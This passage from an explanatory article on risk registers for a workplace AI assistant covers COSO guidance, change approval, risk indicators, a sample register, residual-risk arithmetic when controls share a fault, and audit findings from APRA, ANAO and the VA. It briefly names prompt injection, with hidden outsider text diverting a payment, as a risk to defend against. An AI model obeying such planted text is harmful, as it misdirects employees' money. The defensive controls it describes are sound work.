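COSO recommends assessing each weakness for its severity, cause and scope, and logging the remedy and the follow-up test. It adds causes that an ordinary IT review might overlook, such as badly written prompts, retrieval faults and changes by a supplier. In this example the cause is that the finance officer had no deputy, which has nothing to do with AI. The remedy is to appoint a deputy, but the employer shouldn't close the case until the deputy has done the comparison during the officer's next absence.

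### Approving changes

COSO wants organisations to control prompts, thresholds and the documents used in retrieval as they would other system settings, with a version history, documented approvals and a way to restore earlier versions.

Suppose finance wants to raise the payment limit from £200 to £500. A developer makes the change, the head of finance operations approves it, and a second developer releases it. Finance then reviews the first 50 payments above the old limit. The review follows a COSO example in which an accounting team samples entries after any change to the threshold for automatic posting.

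To test this process, an auditor should start from the versions that actually ran. The payment log contains a code for the standing instructions in force at each call, so if she finds 13 different codes but only 12 approvals, she knows that one version ran without approval. If she starts from the 12 approvals instead and traces each to a release, she may find all 12 in order and miss the thirteenth version.

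A small employer may have only one developer, who writes and releases every change. The PCAOB recognises that smaller companies have fewer people to divide duties among, and has auditors judge whether their alternative controls work. One alternative is an automatic email to the head of finance operations after every change, provided the developer can't switch it off.

### Choosing indicators

A key risk indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold that triggers a review of the risk. COSO suggests some for each type of AI capability in its Appendix B. For knowledge retrieval, they include how completely summaries cite their sources, how many of the approved sources the system covers, and how many summaries reviewers had to correct. The profile for human–AI collaboration adds the share of sessions with citations, the number of blocked prompts, data leaks and completed training. (Readers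 may miss this profile because the appendix repeats the heading for knowledge retrieval above it.)

Several of these are poor measures of risk. A rise in blocked prompts could come from more attacks or from a stricter filter, and people can complete a course without learning anything. The number of leaks measures harm more directly, but it includes only those that somebody noticed.

An example from COSO shows why counting citations isn't enough. A marketing team used an AI system to summarise competitors' product launches. After a supplier changed its software, one data source stopped updating, and the system kept producing summaries that omitted a major competitor's new product, even though every statement in them could have had a citation. The team added automatic checks that its sources were up to date. The invented employer could do the same by counting, every night, the pages in its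 search index that differ from the current policies. That number should be zero, and nobody can lower it without reducing the risk.

### The assembled register

Here is the invented employer's register, shortened to one line for each risk. The developers have now finished the payment program change that was outstanding when PAY-01 first appeared. A new model version or an incident triggers a check of every row, so the last column lists only the other triggers. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real register would name each owner.

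| Risk | Owner | Controls | Indicator and threshold | Also review after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAY-01: payment to the wrong employee | Head of finance operations | Program checks the claimant and uses the payroll account; daily comparison | Payments without a matching claim: any | A change to payroll or to the staff doing the comparison |
| PAY-02: hidden text diverts a payment | Head of finance operations | Requests may contain only a claim number; alert on extra fields | Requests with extra fields: three a month | A new tool that reads outsiders' text |
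| PAY-03: the same claim paid twice | Head of finance operations | Program changes the claim's status before paying; alert on repeated claim numbers | Repeated claim numbers: any | A change to the expenses system |
| PAY-04: payment of a false claim | Head of finance operations | Manager checks the receipt; £200 limit; comparison with peers | Sampled claims that differ from the receipt: 1% | A change to the limit |
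| POL-01: promise of a refund under an old policy | HR policy manager | Withdrawn pages leave the index at once; monthly citation audit | Out-of-date pages in the index: any | A new document collection |
| LEA-01: employee wrongly told she can't take leave | HR policy manager | Every "no" comes with an application form; HR reads every "no" | Wrong answers found: four a month | A new leave policy |
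| LEA-02: leave booked for the wrong date | Head of HR operations | Employee approves the dates; reminder emails | Dates corrected after a reminder: 1% | A new request form |
| REC-01: HR officer accepts a wrong recommendation | Head of HR operations | Officer decides before seeing a recommended refusal | Planted errors caught: below 80% | New HR officers |
| BAL-01: employee sees a colleague's balance | Head of HR operations | Application supplies the employee number; HR system checks permissions | Lookups where user and record differ: any | A new user group or sign-in system |
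| LOG-01: manager learns what an employee asked | HR director | Two named people can open conversations and must give a reason | Searches without a reason: any | A change in who has access |

The head of finance operations owns four of the ten risks in the register, which is sensible because she can change the payment process. But if she leaves, all four lose their owner at once, so each needs a deputy owner other than her own deputy.

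### Residual risk when controls share a weakness

Residual risk depends on how controls work together. If the ten harmful tool calls a month assumed for the alerts are attempts, there are 120 a year, and prevention that stops 90 per cent of them leaves 12. If alerts flag 90 per cent of those 12 and staff act in time on five in six of the flagged calls, alerts and staff together stop 75 per cent of the 12, and three harmful calls a year succeed.

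This calculation assumes both controls always work. Suppose the sign-in service sometimes gives the application the identity of the last person to use a shared computer. The leave tool then shows an employee her colleague's balance. The alert for BAL-01 compares the user with the owner of the record, but it takes the user's identity from the same sign-in service, so it finds a match and the same fault has disabled both controls.

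If faults of this kind disable all prevention and detection 5 per cent of the time, the result is very different:

```
Both controls working:         120 × 10% × 25%      = 3 a year
Both controls disabled:        120 × 100% × 100%    = 120 a year
Disabled 5% of the time:       95% × 3 + 5% × 120   = 8.85 a year
```

About 8.9 harmful calls now succeed each year, almost three times as many. Six of them happen during the 18 or so days when neither control works.

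Lowering each control's success rate separately would be the wrong way to correct for this. On average, prevention now lets through 14.5 per cent of harmful calls, and detection misses 28.75 per cent of those it should catch. Multiplying these rates gives five successful harmful calls a year, which would be right if the two controls failed at unrelated times. Here they always fail together, so neither can cover for the other.

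The shared fault also changes which improvement is worth making. Raising the detection rate from 75 to 90 per cent would reduce the total from 8.9 to 7.1, while halving the duration of the sign-in fault would reduce it to 5.9.

Nobody knows how common such faults are in practice, but some large firms have the conditions for them. APRA, which regulates Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed some of the largest in late 2025. It found that identity and access systems had not yet adapted to AI agents, and that some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI (APRA, 2026). Checking one model's answers with another adds less protection if the same company runs both and a single outage can stop them.

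The invented employer's controls share other weaknesses. If a fault in the expenses system marks an old claim as approved, the payment program will pay it, and finance's daily comparison will miss the error because the payment matches an approved claim. To find such cases, each owner can list the data, accounts, people and suppliers that each control in the row depends on. If two controls depend on the same one, the employer should either give its failure a separate row or change one of the controls. For BAL-01, it could email each employee a monthly list of her lookups, because she may notice one she never made.

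Prevention and detection can also miss the same calls when neither is faulty. The calls that get past prevention may be the ones that look most ordinary, and alerts are also bad at catching those. If detection stops only 40 per cent of them, 7.2 of the 12 succeed instead of three. The employer should therefore measure detection on the kinds of calls that prevention misses, not on obvious attacks.

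The organisation can also compare its estimate of how many harmful calls will succeed with the number it finds. If it expected three in a year and found nine, chance would be a poor explanation, because unrelated events that average three a year reach nine in less than 1 per cent of years. Finding only one would be less informative, because others may have gone unnoticed.

### When to reopen an entry

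The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* warns that an AI system has no "final version" to validate against. COSO recommends updating a register when models, documents or settings change, without waiting for the annual review, and reassessing the risk before the change affects anyone's work. For an internal assistant, five kinds of event matter most:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
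| New model version | The fixed test questions, the citations and the planted errors |
| New connector | Whether the assistant can now read outsiders' text, read confidential files or send anything out |
| New document collection | Who may read it, who keeps it current and whether it contradicts existing pages |
| New user group | Permissions, and what counts as normal use for the alerts |
| Incident | The row concerned, and every row that relies on the same control |

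A product can gain a connector without changing its name. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patients' records. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reported that neither tool could search the web at the time. The department's health service later reported that it had enabled web search in Copilot Chat. Web search gives a tool more current information, but it also lets strangers' text reach the model. An employer that makes this change should reopen its entry for prompt injection first.

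Incidents should include cases where a control prevented harm. If the payment program rejects a request containing a stranger's account number, the employer has lost nothing but should still reassess the likelihood of PAY-02.

An employer can reassess before a change only if it hears about the change in time. APRA found little evidence that firms' contracts with AI suppliers covered model updates or incident notification. An employer without such a clause can check for changes by asking its assistant the same 50 questions every week. The answers will always vary a little, so the employer should first record how much they normally vary, then look for weeks when they vary more.

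Too many reviews can also cause approval fatigue. If the supplier updates the model every month and each of ten rows takes two hours to review, the owners will spend 240 hours a year on updates alone. It is better to run the tests first and fully review only the rows where a result or an indicator has changed. Every row should also have an annual review date, in case nobody notices a trigger.

### Whether registers reduce harm

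Several reviews have found that organisations write controls more readily than they carry them out. Most of the firms in APRA's review accepted that existing standards applied to AI, but few had put their governance into practice. Many had no technical means to stop staff from using AI tools outside the approved controls and relied on policies or later checks instead. APRA also criticised firms for relying on samples and one-off tests of systems that change over time. It gave no figures for these findings.

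Australia's national audit office, ANAO, found that 74 per cent of the country's tax office's AI models in production had no completed ethics assessment in August 2024, although the tax office's own framework required one. ANAO also found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models the tax office had built and deployed since July 2023. The tax office agreed to all seven of the audit's recommendations. The models were mainly for analysing data, so the figures can't be applied directly to chatbots.

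The same gap appears across the Australian government. Mallesons, a law firm, cites ANAO figures for 56 public bodies that used AI in the year to June 2024. Of these, 36 had policies on AI governance, but only 15 had policies on checking that it worked.

Surveys of companies support this, although they are weaker evidence. A-Team Insight reports that 86 per cent of 411 investment advisers surveyed in 2026 had an acceptable-use policy for AI, more than the 80 per cent that had formally adopted AI. FF News' *AuditBoard Research Finds Only 25 Percent of Businesses Have Fully Implemented AI* reports that only a quarter of businesses had fully implemented a governance programme. AuditBoard sells risk-management software, so it benefits from finding a shortfall. Deloitte, which sells advice to banks, found that banks were stronger on AI principles and policies than on organisation and skills.

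Critics could conclude that a risk register is mostly paperwork that staff fill in to satisfy auditors, and that a full table reassures directors about controls nobody operates. The register may even favour the wrong controls. COSO promotes its guidance as "audit-ready", but a control that is easy to document isn't necessarily the one that prevents the most harm. For example, removing the notes box from the leave form stops a leak completely but produces no monthly evidence, while a training course produces a certificate for every employee.

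VA OIG (2026) reported in a January memo that the VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. It also could not identify notes that AI had written, so nobody could check past notes for patterns of error. VA OIG concluded that the lack of a process prevented a feedback loop that could improve the tools. Without a record, staff can mistake the same error at several hospitals for unrelated accidents.

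The department's classification of its tools was part of the problem. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised users' responsibility, so the tools were exempt from the minimum risk controls. Yet the department classed a dedicated tool for writing clinical notes as high-impact, which required advance testing and human oversight. Staff used the chat tools for similar notes, and 79 of the 135 prompts in a shared library were clinical. A register organised by task would have made this inconsistency easier to spot than one organised by product.

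The memo had some effect. By June, VA OIG reported more communication between the patient safety centre and the AI teams, and work to let staff report AI-related events through the existing incident system. This is evidence that recording a weakness in writing can change what an organisation does, though it doesn't yet show that fewer patients come to harm.

The findings from Australia also count against controls that exist only on paper, rather than against registers that people maintain and act on. But if defenders of registers blame every failure on poor maintenance, no evidence could ever count against registers.

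Evidence on outcomes is missing. The two Australian reviews and the VA's examined how organisations manage AI, so they can't show whether those with a register suffer less harm than those without. Even a direct comparison could mislead, because careful employers are more likely both to keep a register and to restrict their tools. A new register may also increase recorded incidents by giving staff somewhere to report them.

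One employer can't settle from its own incidents whether a register reduces harmful calls. If a register halved the number of successful harmful calls from six a year to three, the employer would need about eight years of records before the register and eight after to detect the difference reliably. A group with 40 subsidiaries could learn more quickly by choosing 20 at random to start their registers a year before the others. During that year, it could plant the same errors in all 40 and compare how many got through in subsidiaries with and without registers.

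Until somebody does this, an employer has to judge its register by its cost and the changes it leads to. Keeping ten rows current might take 60 hours a year, or £1,800 at £30 an hour. If the 8.9 harmful calls that still succeed were each a wrong payment of £80, preventing them all would save only about £700. The case for the register therefore depends on rare, expensive events and on harms without a price, such as carer's leave that an employee never took. The employer can also list what it did in the past year because of the register, such as lowering a limit, removing a tool or appointing a deputy. If the assistant has changed in that time but the list is empty, the critics are right about that register.
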